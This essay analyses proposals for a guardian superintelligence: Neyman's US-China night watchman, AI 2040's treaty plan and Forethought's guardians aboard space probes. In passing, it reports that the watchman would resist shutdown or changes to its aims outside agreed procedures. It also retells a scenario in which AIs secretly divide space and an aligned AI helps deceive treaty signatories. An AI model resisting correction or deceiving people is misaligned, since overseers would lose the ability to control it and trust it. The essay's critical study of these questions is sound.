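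They also tried it on Newton's cradle, the desk toy in which five hanging balls pass motion from one end to the other. An older method, which assumed a fixed boundary, always labelled the middle ball as the object. The new one most often labelled whichever balls were moving as the object. Its second most common result labelled the moving ball as an object on one side of the cradle and as part of the environment on the other. People see the toy in both ways, so this is a success for a theory of perception. It would be a serious problem for a guardian AI, however, if a person became part of the environment by crossing a room.

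In the last experiment, particles formed something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed for up to 11 objects, and the algorithm found five: a disordered state, a simple membrane, a complex membrane, a disordered nucleus and a tight nucleus. Some of these are the same part at different stages. If a guardian identified people this way, someone would have to tell it that a child and the adult she becomes are one person, and that her heart is part of her rather than a separate person. The algorithm also does not calculate infiltration, so even correct labels would not show whether anyone had violated a boundary.

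*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (Possati, 2026) extended the algorithm for product design. Its version takes data about a physical object and a list of what the object must do, and penalises any boundary that fails to meet those requirements. The requirements dominate the result when the data are weak, and determine it entirely when the data are completely uninformative. That is sensible for a cup, whose designer knows what it is for, but if a guardian used the same method on people, whoever wrote the requirements would decide the hard cases.

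## Neyman's night watchman as a treaty between great powers

Most countries have borders that other countries recognise, so a guardian that protected countries would seldom have to work out where a boundary runs. Eric Neyman proposed such a guardian in July 2025. He had specialised at Columbia University in mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result, and he now works on aligning AI. He developed the plan during a week at Forethought, which did not endorse it. He learned only afterwards that Dalrymple and the technology theorist Eric Drexler had been considering similar ideas in 2022.

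*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a plan in which the United States and China agree to build one night watchman together instead of racing to build superintelligence. In Neyman's scenario, the race is already under way, war looks possible, and people expect to go from making most important decisions without much AI help to having a superintelligence within a year or two. The plan also assumes that engineers have basically solved alignment, which nobody has done yet, so that an AI will do what its designers intend.

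### The seven duties

The night watchman's main duty is to keep the peace. Neyman wants it to stop invasions and catastrophes such as genocide or the release of an engineered virus, and to leave one-off murders to national police. Nozick's state, by contrast, exists largely to prevent such murders. Neyman puts countries in the place of citizens and mostly leaves each government to deal with its own people. Genocide is an exception, because governments often commit it inside their own borders.

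The watchman has to observe the world closely enough to keep the peace, but no more closely than that. Neyman thinks invasions are easy to spot and guesses that detecting bioterrorism is "ultimately not that hard". One commenter suggested AI inspectors that could search anywhere for self-replicating weapons. Unlike human inspectors, they could then have their memories wiped, leaving only a report on those weapons. Another commenter replied that people would have no reason to believe the searches were only for weapons, and that governments would be tempted to use them for other purposes.

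The watchman must also prevent competing superintelligences, either by stopping the training runs that might produce them or by auditing the results. To make this bearable for countries that want powerful AI, it would keep improving itself, which would raise the level of AI it could safely allow others to have. It might pay for this by doing business in the world economy. It would also resist any attempt to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures agreed in advance. Preventing competitors and resisting such attempts correspond to the night-watchman state's monopoly on force.

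The other three are harder to find in Nozick. The watchman would block premature claims to space. Neyman imagines a treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other major powers its parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way beyond the Earth. He thinks nobody today should honour it, because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not know what they were giving away. Likewise, if Singapore bought a large part of the reachable universe and sent out probes to settle it, the watchman should stop the probes. A night-watchman state enforces even foolish contracts, as long as nobody used force or fraud, but Neyman's watchman would cancel this one.

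The watchman would also prevent other kinds of lock-in, and Neyman's example is authoritarian rule that AI makes permanent. This would again involve the watchman in countries' internal affairs, and the clause would be awkward to propose to the Chinese Communist Party.

Finally, the watchman would prevent underhanded negotiation. Neyman's example is the United States threatening to draw a lot of pictures of Muhammad unless Muslim countries sign a deal. An ordinary state forbids some kinds of blackmail, but the drawings use no force and take nobody's property. The threat is objectionable because the United States would make the drawings only to extract a concession, so the watchman would have to judge motives to identify such threats.

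### Russia and Poland

In Neyman's example, the watchman sees Russia preparing to invade Poland. It tells the Russian government that it can see the preparations and that the invasion will fail, because the watchman is far more powerful. The rational response is to back off. If Russia goes ahead anyway, the watchman destroys its weapons without injuring any humans.

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation so terrible that an attacker may doubt anyone would carry it out. A guardian that only breaks tanks has much less reason to hesitate. The Russian government would still have to believe that the watchman could break its tanks, and the first government to get a warning might ignore the warning to test whether it could.

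The promise not to injure anyone would be hard to keep. A moving tank has a crew, and disabling a submarine at sea endangers everyone aboard. Destroying weapons while they are parked would be safer, but the watchman would then have to judge whether their owner intended to attack. Russia described its build-up near Ukraine in early 2022 as exercises and invaded within weeks, but other build-ups really are exercises. If the watchman acted early, it would sometimes disarm a country that was not going to attack, while waiting would make it harder to spare the soldiers. A superintelligence might well have subtler methods, such as disabling the fuel supply. Whatever the method, once Russia had lost its weapons it would depend on the watchman for protection against everybody else.

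### Writing the mandate and checking it

Neyman wants the major powers to first negotiate a document setting out the watchman's duties, similar to the specifications AI companies write for their models' behavior. The powers would then see enough of the training to be confident that the AI had learned to follow the document and that nobody had hidden a backdoor in the AI. He doesn't know whether this is too much to expect, but he thinks something about half as good is realistic, with the powers mostly trusting the process.

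Neyman cites the United States Constitution as a precedent. The American states disagreed about the slave trade and about whether large and small states should have equal representation, but they compromised because many possible unions were better than none. The powers in his scenario would also have AI to help them look for a deal.

The precedent is good evidence that rivals can agree under pressure, but weaker evidence for Neyman's claim that a watchman would lock in almost nothing. The compromise on the slave trade prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, which harmed people who had no say in the agreement. The compromise on representation gave each state two senators, and under the Constitution no state can lose its equal vote without its own consent. That compromise still holds more than two centuries later. The powers would negotiate the watchman's duties during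 an arms race, and any concession they made to get a signature could last as long.

Checking the finished AI might fail even if alignment works. In the scenario *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, written in early 2026, three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce an arms control treaty between the United States, China and a handful of other countries. They also build in a private agreement to divide up outer space. Two of the AIs, which are pursuing their own goals, get three-quarters of space between them. The third, Elara-3, is loyal to the United States and reports everything to the White House, which accepts the deal and keeps it secret. China's leaders sign the treaty without knowing about the deal, and their government later falls.

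The story isn't evidence of how likely such deception is. But Elara-3 was aligned, and it still helped deceive the other signatories because it was aligned to one of them. If governments use their own AIs to design and inspect a watchman, each government needs some way to check the others' work. The wait for a watchman is also a burden in the story, because the countries shut down roughly 90% of the world's AI computing power before Consensus-1 is ready, and making enough of the special chips it runs on takes most of a year.

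One of Neyman's commenters doubted that any watchman could be neutral. Training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. The commenter inferred that the effects of training for good behaviour spread in the same way, so a well-aligned watchman would have many values besides keeping the peace, and governments choosing a watchman would know this.

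### Unclear cases and amendments

For cases the negotiators did not foresee, Neyman suggests a court-like body of humans, AIs or humans with AI advisers. Alternatively, the watchman could simulate a named panel of people and do what they would agree on, or it could work out a fair bargain between the world powers in proportion to their strength. He says the last idea needs to be better specified. As it stands, it would favour Russia over Poland in any doubtful case, even though the reason for having a watchman is to protect the weaker country.

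A commenter questioned whether an AI judge would help, since powerful states have seldom deferred to impartial judges even though they could have found people with little stake in the outcome. The commenter also thought that states could already make strong commitments, for example by agreeing that the others would use nuclear weapons on whoever broke a rule. In the commenter's view, they don't because they don't know what to commit to. That seems too quick, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor border violation, whereas a watchman could respond in proportion. The commenter did allow that impartial enforcement might be a big gain, since an AI could watch for one purpose without exploiting what it saw.

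Changing the watchman's duties, or retiring it, would take a consensus of the world's major powers. Neyman doesn't want the rule to name the United States and China, because they may not matter in 100 years. He credits Rose Hadshar with a comparison to an important old treaty that still gave significant power to the Vatican. The rule would therefore need a test for which countries count as major powers. A test based on population would give India a veto, and a test based on nuclear weapons would give North Korea a veto.

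### Giving up war, and Taiwan

A commenter, apparently the one Helm-Burger called "solhando", doubted that any major nation would give up invasion as a last resort. Leaders might want to stop rogue superintelligences but still refuse if it meant losing much of their present power.

Neyman answers that the alternative is worse, because a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage is about to lose the option of a successful war anyway. This argument works only if the government sees the advantage coming and believes in it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that China would probably notice an American lead in time if the lead grew over months or years, though an unexpected breakthrough might surprise China. But it also argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, so the lead might not be decisive. If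 it isn't, China and Russia have less need of a treaty. A night watchman would also struggle to stop either of them from invading a neighbour, since the invader could threaten to use nuclear weapons if the watchman interfered.

Neyman expects Taiwan to be a sticking point. Ideally the watchman would prevent a Chinese invasion, but he accepts that the treaty might need an explicit exception to get China to sign. He calls this sad but perhaps necessary.

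An exception that let China attack Taiwan would also have to let the United States defend it, or the watchman would be helping China win. But letting both fight would permit a war between two nuclear powers, which the watchman exists mainly to prevent. Without any exception, China might not sign the treaty. Another commenter asked what would happen if China sent police to Taiwan to arrest people. The watchman would have to decide whether that was an invasion or ordinary law enforcement, which depends on whether Taiwan is part of China.

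The same commenter gave the example of a persecuted ethnic group that tries to secede, and concluded that no simple and unambiguous rules can describe international politics without loopholes. That is probably true, but it is also true of every legal system, and Neyman's plan has the usual remedies, which make the watchman workable but not neutral. The negotiators settle the disputes they can foresee, and a panel settles the rest. In that example, the watchman would stop the killing, but a panel would have to decide whether the group's province had become a country with its own borders.

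### What happens when talks fail

A commenter pointed out that countries bargain knowing they can go to war as a last resort. If war is banned, the result of every negotiation depends on what the new last resort is. Negotiators call this last resort a BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement. Sebenius (2016), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, notes that a more attractive BATNA often increases a party's bargaining power.

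Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Countries A and B both want a group of unclaimed asteroids worth 100 units. A has the stronger armed forces and B has the better rockets. If they fought, A would have a 70% chance of winning everything and each side would lose 15 units in the war, so fighting is worth 55 to A and 15 to B. A settlement saves the 30 units the war would waste. If they split the saving equally, A ends up with 70 and B with 30.

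Now suppose a watchman bans the war. If asteroids are first come, first served, B would get 80 units' worth and A would get 20, but each would lose 10 units by racing. If nobody may take anything without an agreement, neither gets anything until they agree.

| If talks fail | A's fallback | B's fallback | A's share of a deal | B's share of a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 55 | 15 | 70 | 30 |
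| First come, first served | 10 | 70 | 20 | 80 |
| Nobody may take anything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

A would lose 50 units under one version of the watchman and 20 under the other, so it has a reason to reject both. It might still sign if it valued protection from a catastrophic war at, say, 60 units, because even the worse version would then leave it with 80 instead of 70. The commenter accepted that a compromise might be possible if the gains were large enough. But the powers would have to choose the rule for space before they switched the watchman on, and Neyman had hoped to leave such questions to wiser people later.

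His ban on premature claims is a partial answer because, like the bottom row of the table, it gives nobody anything yet and lets the division be decided later. But the ban isn't neutral, because it gives every party whose agreement is necessary equal bargaining power, however weak that party was before, and somebody has to decide which parties those are. Neyman admits that he hasn't worked out how space should become available over time.

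The commenter thought that present property rights plus a ban on war might be a reasonable fallback for the Earth. That would also freeze present borders, so a government that expected the freeze would have a reason to seize disputed land first.

### Why the list of duties grows

A critic, apparently called solhando by Helm-Burger, complained that the post slips in ideas that go beyond a night watchman and would make countries reject a deal. The critic argued that most bargaining is underhanded in some sense, because it uses leverage to change what the other side does, and that most countries would not want to give that up. The ban on space claims also seemed unnecessary to the critic. If Britain had acquired the Milky Way in 1700, everyone would ignore the claim now, just as most of the world ignored the Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between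 them.

The complaint about bargaining is fair, but the one about space doesn't account for the watchman's ban on war. Other countries could ignore the Treaty of Tordesillas because they had ships and guns. Under a night watchman, nobody could use force to remove Singapore's settlers from a galaxy they had already occupied, so early claims would be much more durable than they were in the past. A watchman that protects whatever people have therefore needs some rule about how they may acquire it.

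The ban on extortion has a similar origin. Governments that can no longer threaten to invade will look for other threats. Another commenter worried about propaganda, and imagined one superpower ordering a superintelligence to disrupt the other's culture. The watchman could prevent that too, but it would run into Dalrymple's problem of defining propaganda, and a slightly wrong definition might cause lock-in. Each new prohibition makes the remaining legal methods more valuable, which is a reason to prohibit some of them too, so Neyman's list could easily get longer during negotiations.

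Some readers thought the proposal was already too modest. One said that anyone who had solved alignment might do better to build a superintelligence that maximised flourishing. The critic of the extra duties argued that if extinction is a real possibility, nobody should give a superintelligence the power to settle international conflicts, and if it isn't, people should aim for much more.

The dilemma leaves out the situation Neyman is writing about, in which AIs are obedient but the people who control them might still start a nuclear war. Extinction is still possible in that situation, and a superintelligence could help prevent it. He also has a good reason to aim for less than flourishing, since the American and Chinese governments would each have cause to fear the other's version of it. But if alignment is only mostly solved, the warning in the first half of the dilemma still applies.

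### Looser arrangements

Neyman, drawing on ideas from Ashwin Acharya, offers several variants in case the full plan is too ambitious. In one, the two powers could each build a watchman. The Chinese one might oversee the United States and its allies, while the American one oversaw everybody else, including China. Neither government would have to trust a joint machine, but the two watchmen could deadlock, a problem Neyman leaves open. For example, if China moved against Taiwan, the American watchman might try to stop it and the Chinese watchman might try to stop the American one.

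The arrangement also needs the two to stay roughly equal. *AI 2027 Response*, a critique of a scenario in which rival American and Chinese AIs agree to build a joint successor, doubts that they could enforce such a contract, since a lead of even a few months might leave one far cleverer than the other. It adds that the weaker AI might still be able to do catastrophic harm, which would give it some bargaining power. The result would be a balance of terror, which is what Neyman's plan was meant to replace. A commenter preferred to give each watchman a separate territory and let people leave one they disliked for another.

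Separate systems for separate threats look more promising. One could guard against engineered diseases, another could prevent the release of unsafe AI, and a third could mediate between governments. The disease system would not need rules about Taiwan's status, so countries could agree to it without first settling their border disputes. Neyman also suggests dividing the work by function, as the American constitution does, with one system choosing an action, another checking that the mandate allows it, and another carrying it out.

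If countries won't give a watchman the resources to shoot down missiles, it could rely on diplomacy instead. A superhuman mediator might prevent many wars that begin in misunderstanding, but it could do little to stop a government that understood the situation and wanted its neighbour's land.

### Treaties without a guardian

Neyman's last alternative is a conventional treaty, for a world in which AI improves gradually and people don't fully trust it. The powers would build stronger AIs step by step and verify each other's training. The main treaty proposals of 2026 are closer to this than to a night watchman, because they do not assume that alignment has been solved.

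Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted an agreement that forbids its members to build superintelligence at all. According to Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, it would limit the computation used in AI training and verify the limits by tracking chips. They think it would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but that the political will does not yet exist. Governments would enforce the agreement, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), first with sanctions and, if other methods failed, with narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. No country has to give up war as a last resort, so the treaty avoids one of the main objections to Neyman's plan, but such an operation could start a larger war.

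The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which the two countries jointly regulate advanced AI, so each can take time over safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

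Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a common danger does not settle which country ends up stronger. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would make it attractive in Beijing and unacceptable in Washington. A deal that kept a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. The objection applies with more force to a night watchman because, unlike a treaty, a country that regretted it could not withdraw. In May 2026 the American and Chinese heads of state agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026), but a dialogue does not commit either side to such an arrangement.

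Readers of *AI 2040* also argued about whether such a deal would hold. One wanted Chinese officials and researchers constantly present in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient way to build a superintelligence, and each could run one in secret. A night watchman that both sides trusted might catch them, but they would have to build a superintelligence first, which Plan A puts off until 2040.

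## A night watchman aboard every space probe

In the epilogue to *AI 2040*, superintelligence has arrived safely and people divide up space. Everyone gets a ticket, which they can keep or sell, worth on average about a ten-billionth of the universe humanity can reach. The AI Futures Project discusses the rules in a supplement, the "Space Governance Plan", which it lists under speculative analysis. Owners may not enslave or torture anyone, or seize other people's space.

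To enforce the rule about property, the project suggests requiring every probe sent to settle another star system to carry a guardian. The guardian would stop the colony from launching probes to take other people's resources. The project makes this suggestion in a passing remark that Forethought quotes, and Forethought turned it into a full proposal in August 2026. Forethought's guardians would make everyone respect property and stop anyone from destroying the universe or causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

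A man who tortures one prisoner in his cellar breaks the AI Futures Project's rules but perhaps not Forethought's, which cover only galactic-scale harms. A guardian enforcing the AI Futures Project's rules would have to know what happens inside private homes.

### What the rules leave open

The AI Futures Project accepts that advanced superintelligences might have to think hard about what counts as torture. They would need to know which experiences are negative, and whether a painful experience is acceptable if a very good life depends on it. The hardest cases for a guardian would probably involve software, where it might have to decide whether a program is suffering or only behaving as if it were.

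A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why people would stop there. AIs that could answer these questions could probably answer most other important questions in philosophy with slightly more time, so the delegates negotiating a treaty on space could first ask them what an ideal civilisation looks like. This objection threatens the whole case for a short mandate. Nozick defended a framework for many communities partly because nobody knows which kind of society is best, and delegates who could find out would have less reason to accept only a few prohibitions.

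One of the scenario's authors largely agreed, replying that the AIs might well be able to solve nearly all such problems and that people should let them. The author had meant the epilogue's rules as a concrete example of possible answers. The author also conceded that superintelligent AIs may not be good at philosophy by default, and regretted not thinking about this more carefully. Under Plan A, many people would spend years working with AIs of roughly human ability, and the author hopes they would make progress on this problem.

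The objection is weaker than it seems, because a guardian could act on the clear cases and leave the rest alone, just as courts convict torturers without a complete theory of ethics. For minds very unlike human ones, though, there may be few clear cases. A short list also has a political advantage. When another reader complained that such conversations now rarely mention Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a defender of the scenario answered that a plan should fit into one paragraph that a fairly smart person would read and accept as fair. The defender knew of no such paragraph for extrapolated volition.

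Other critics dislike what the rules would permit. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* calls Plan A's future one to be grateful for, in the best 5% of expected outcomes, but objects that it would turn differences in wealth from before advanced AI into permanent ownership of the cosmos. Some people would buy up other people's galaxies and leave a permanent underclass, though a rich one by the standards of 2026. A guardian that enforced property rights would make this much harder to undo, because it would have to prevent the revolutions and confiscations that have broken up many great fortunes on Earth.

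Buyers might be able to afford more than a small minority of the tickets, though one reader doubted it. If they had $100 trillion, an invented figure, they could offer ten billion people $10,000 each, and plenty of people might accept that for a galaxy they never expected to visit.

The same reader objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. The defender replied that agreeing to live and let live had worked better than most other ways of ending religious wars, and that dogmatic settlers probably wouldn't keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. A third participant pointed out that a believer could prevent this change by telling an AI assistant to keep him faithful, and that others might copy him to prove their own loyalty.

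The third participant seems to have the better argument, since the religions that softened over the centuries had no such tool. The bans on slavery and torture might never apply, because everyone in the colony could be comfortable and, as far as anyone could tell, willing. The defender suggested also banning permanent commitments by people who have little idea what they are giving up. To enforce that rule, a guardian would have to judge how well people understand their own choices, which goes far beyond protecting property.

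### Why punishment would come too late

Forethought calls a universe of fully independent colonies "galactic anarchy". Some people find this prospect attractive, and the investor Peter Thiel has described space as a limitless opportunity to escape from world politics. Within a country, the state can wait until somebody breaks the law and then punish them, but over interstellar distances the delay would be far too long.

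Suppose an aggressor conquers a galaxy 2.5 million light-years from its nearest powerful neighbour, about the distance from the Milky Way to Andromeda. The neighbour sees the attack 2.5 million years later, and any fleet it sends needs at least as long again to arrive. By then, the conquerors have had at least five million years to enjoy what they took and prepare its defences. The neighbour may not send a fleet at all, since it alone would supply the resources for a punishment that benefits everyone else. Forethought expects most galaxies to stay out of such conflicts and strengthen their own defences.

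Ruling from Earth would be difficult even at the distance of the nearest stars. Forethought, crediting Kevin Kohler, notes that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. Light takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, about 17 times as long. Nobody knows how quickly a government loses control as the delay grows, so a few nearby colonies might still accept rule from Earth, but colonies in distant galaxies would be very unlikely to.

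A guardian already present avoids the delay and can act before the harm is done. But it has to recognise an attack from the preparations for it, as Neyman's watchman would on the Polish border. If it made a mistake in a distant colony, nobody else could correct it in time.

### Three harms

If defence has the advantage in space, most star systems could live in peace without a guardian, but Forethought argues that a single rogue system could still do three kinds of enormous harm.

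The first is a wasteful race for resources. Accelerating a probe to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times as much energy as accelerating it to 99%. On a journey of a million light-years, the faster probe arrives roughly 9,000 years earlier. If whoever arrives first owns the galaxy, each competitor has a reason to spend the extra energy, even though doing so doesn't increase the resources available there. The race would also favour settlers who care about little except acquiring more. Forethought does not know how serious the waste would be, because it is unclear whether anyone could quickly harvest most of a star's energy to launch probes. Dividing space in advance, as in *AI 2040*, would remove much of the motive if something enforced the division.

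The second harm is the destruction of everything within reach. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a sufficiently advanced civilisation might be able to push a small region into a lower one. The change, called false vacuum decay, would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path, and no warning could arrive before it. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, puts the chance that anyone could ever trigger this deliberately at about 25%. Jordan Stone has catalogued other possible ways for one civilisation to destroy all the others along with itself, all of them scientifically uncertain.

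The third is suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming, in effect a much larger version of Yudkowsky's hell polis, protected by the same strong defences.

Each colony might be very unlikely to do any of these things, but there could be very many colonies, all slowly drifting away from the culture that founded them. For illustration, if one star system in a million goes rogue, a billion systems would produce a thousand rogues. Forethought imagines billions of galaxies with millions of settled systems in each, which makes at least 10¹⁵ systems and, at the same rate, at least a billion rogues. Yudkowsky's deck of cards analogy applies here too, except that for the first and third harms, the damage grows with the number of rogues and no single rogue has to defeat everybody else.

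Vacuum decay, by contrast, is a danger only if physics allows it, in which case a single rogue could trigger it. Binder's estimate implies a 75% chance that this danger doesn't exist. The other 25% would still justify great caution, since a universe with enough independent colonies would very likely include one that tried.

### What the guardian does

Forethought would require every probe leaving the solar system to carry a guardian. It acknowledges that this is stricter than necessary, because a slow probe, or one that can't build copies of itself, threatens nobody. The guardians must be ready before anyone launches a probe that could win a race for space or found a colony capable of destroying the universe. Nobody knows yet how advanced such a probe would have to be.

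Sending the guardian later might not work. If a probe leaves at 99% of the speed of light and a guardian follows ten years later at 99.9%, the guardian needs about 1,100 years to catch up. By then the probe could have passed many stars and founded colonies at some of them. If both travel at the same speed, the guardian arrives ten years after the probe and may find a colony strong enough to destroy it.

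Once the probe reaches its destination, the guardian has to stay stronger than everything the colonists build. It would watch industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligences, allowing a new superintelligence only if it shared the guardian's aims or was unable to interfere with it. It would also have to audit how the colony used its computers, or have a trusted delegate do so, since people could hide weapons research or vast numbers of suffering minds in ordinary-looking computation. Bostrom described "freedom tags", surveillance devices that everyone would wear so that nobody could secretly build a weapon capable of ending civilisation. Forethought hopes that watching large industrial sites would be enough, which would be true only if a superweapon could not be built elsewhere.

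No probe could leave the colony without a copy of the guardian, and every probe would have to obey any rules people had set against racing. Each guardian would therefore launch the next generation, and a damaged copy could pass on its fault to every colony descended from it. If each copying had a one-in-a-million chance of introducing an undetected fault, a chain of 10,000 colonies, each founded by the one before, would have about a 1% chance of acquiring one. Existing error correction can make copying far more reliable than that, and Forethought would add backups and software with mathematical proofs of its behaviour.

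Guardians could also enforce contracts between people who could never check on each other. In Forethought's example, Earl on Earth agrees to use some of his resources to run hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, computers running Earl look much like any others. If Andy cheats, Earl may keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. A guardian in Andromeda could inspect Andy's computers and make him keep his promise. The service would be optional, and it fits Nozick's night-watchman state well because enforcing contracts is one of that state's few jobs.

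Collecting taxes fits the night watchman role less well. Forethought tentatively suggests that guardians could tax people to fund public goods such as scientific research, defence against aliens and impartial moral purposes. Defence is a proper task for a night watchman, but Nozick would not have let it tax people for other people's moral projects. Forethought would tolerate some tax evasion, but the watch for vacuum decay would have to be almost perfect because vacuum decay could end the universe.

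### One design or many

Giving the guardians a decisive advantage in every colony creates a new danger, because if they all shared a fault, everyone would be unable to stop them. Forethought considers using very different designs that enforce the same code, but notes that more designs mean more chances for one to be flawed.

Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and the flaws are independent. These inputs are illustrative too.

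| Number of designs | Chance that at least one is flawed | Chance that all are flawed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 18% | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
| 100 | 63% | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ |

With one design, there is a 1% chance that every guardian fails. With 20 designs, the chance that every guardian fails is negligible, but there is an 18% chance that at least one design is flawed, and each flawed design affects the twentieth of all colonies that it guards. The average share of colonies with a flawed guardian is 1% in every row.

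Whether the guardians should share one design depends on the harm a rogue colony could do. If a single rogue colony could destroy the universe, one design is much safer than 20, because a flaw is less likely to appear anywhere. If the worst it could do is torture its own inhabitants, the expected amount of torture is the same either way, but using several designs ensures that some colonies escape. The choice therefore depends partly on whether a colony could trigger vacuum decay, which is uncertain.

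Forethought aims for reliability so high that the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, is far below one. With a billion colonies, the failure rate for each must be far below one in a billion. A shared design can fall far short of this standard even if it will probably never fail. If there is a 1% chance that all billion guardians fail together and a 99% chance that none do, the expected number of failures is ten million. When a single failure is enough to cause the harm, the chance of at least one failure would be a better measure than the expected number.

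Putting several designs on the same probe might ease the trade-off. If every probe carried three, and any two could overrule the third, the guardians would fail only when at least two designs were flawed. If each design had the same 1% chance of being flawed, the probability of failure would be about 0.03%, far lower than with either one design or 20 used separately. This assumes that two sound guardians could contain a flawed third and that the flaws are independent. Designs made by the same civilisation with the same training methods might well share flaws. Using several designs also wouldn't help if the code they all enforced was mistaken.

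### Changing the code

Forethought's first worry is lock-in, because a code that is too broad and too hard to change could prevent moral progress. Forethought is glad that no past government could fix its laws forever. But a code that is too narrow would have loopholes, and one that is too easy to change would let rogue actors rewrite it. Forethought therefore wants people to think for a long time before anyone launches the probes, and preferably to wait until technology has nearly stopped advancing, so that they know which dangers the guardians must prevent.

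After launch, legitimate authorities could still send updates, such as a new prohibition that people had voted for, and every guardian would adopt them. A vote that included Andromeda would take about 7.5 million years, because the proposal would have to travel out, the ballots back and the result out again. Forethought leaves open who should vote and how. The rules would have to account for digital people, who could copy themselves until they held a majority while the ballots were in transit. The guardians would also need a reliable way to recognise genuine updates, since a successful forgery could change the law in every colony it reached.

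Another kind of update would warn guardians about a newly discovered way to destroy the universe. Forethought expects few of these, because scientists should have learned what is physically possible before space settlement begins. As the universe expands, the most distant colonies will eventually move beyond the reach of any message, and their guardians will have to keep the code they have.

The same expansion could eventually let the arrangement end. Once people have settled every star system they can reach, and the galaxies have drifted so far apart that nothing can travel between them, the guardians could switch themselves off. The race for resources would be over, and a disaster in one galaxy could not spread to the others. Forethought adds that most lives may be lived after this point, especially if civilisations first lie dormant for billions of years, so only a small fraction of people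 would ever live under surveillance.

Forethought acknowledges that switching off the guardians would not prevent vast suffering. If most people live after the switch-off, most of the possible victims of torture do too, and the guardians would neither watch nor protect them. The builders would have to decide whether preventing suffering was a permanent duty, which would require keeping the guardians on, or a temporary one that ended just as the population became largest.

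### Forethought's condition, and a slower start

Forethought wouldn't trust any present government with such power, because surveillance that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It expects people will eventually be able to build provably secure AIs with precisely specified remits, and says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees of this kind. It also accepts that life under even a perfectly working guardian might be worth less for people with certain ideas of freedom or privacy.

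The idea predates both documents. Forethought credits an earlier comment by Avi Parrack, who thought a verifiably restrained enforcer might consist of provably safe intelligent systems, a collection of narrow programs, or both. An enforcer made of narrow programs might be easier to check than a superintelligence, but it would still have to outmatch any superintelligence the colonists built.

A reader of Forethought's essay suggested that people start more slowly by increasing their resources tenfold, seeing what went wrong, and repeating, rather than each receiving a ten-billionth of the reachable universe at once. By the reader's count, about nine such steps would give each person a full share of the Sun's energy. Messages within the solar system take hours instead of years, so people could still intervene when a guardian failed, and they would learn about many kinds of failure before the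 distances became dangerous. They could test whether a guardian leaves people alone when it has no reason to act and whether it accepts an amendment it was built to accept, though they could not reproduce a million years of isolation.

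## Who decides where one agent's domain ends

A guardian, on Earth or in space, can enforce boundaries between agents only after somebody has decided where those boundaries lie. For example, a guardian aboard a space probe can't stop a colony from seizing its neighbour's stars until somebody has decided which stars are the neighbour's. Whoever assigns the domains settles questions of justice, such as who owns the land and how much of a factory's smoke the people nearby must put up with. The objection is that the guardian's makers would decide these matters for everyone while appearing to be neutral.

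### The confectioner and the doctor

An English lawsuit retold in Coase (1960), *The Problem of Social Cost*, illustrates the difficulty. A London confectioner used two large mortars, one of which had stood in the same place for more than 60 years. A doctor moved in next door and, eight years later, built a consulting room against the confectioner's kitchen. The noise and vibration prevented him from listening to his patients' chests, so he sued. In 1879 the court ordered the confectioner to stop using the mortars.

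Coase argued that harm of this kind is reciprocal, even though the confectioner looks like the one causing it. Letting the mortars run harms the doctor, and stopping them harms the confectioner, so the court had to choose which man would bear the harm. The confectioner had disturbed hardly anyone before the doctor built the room, although an invalid lady had once asked him not to start before eight in the morning. The noise is a boundary violation if the doctor's domain includes quiet, but the order to stop is the violation if the confectioner's domain includes making noise in his own kitchen. Even complete measurements of the vibrations in the wall would not show a guardian whose domain had been violated.

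Suppose the machinery is worth £100 a year to the confectioner and the noise costs the doctor £60. If the doctor has a right to quiet, the confectioner can pay him £80 to put up with the noise, and both gain £20. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, the doctor would pay at most £60 for silence, which isn't enough to make the confectioner stop. The machinery runs in both cases, as Coase showed it must if bargaining costs nothing, but the doctor ends up £20 better off if he holds the right and £60 worse off if the confectioner does. They also can't bargain until they know who holds the right.

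*Understanding the Problem of Social Cost* points out that costless bargaining was an imaginary case. When a factory's smoke reaches a million people, nobody can negotiate with them all, so the first assignment of rights often determines whether the factory runs. A superintelligence might make such negotiations cheap, but it would still have to know who should pay whom.

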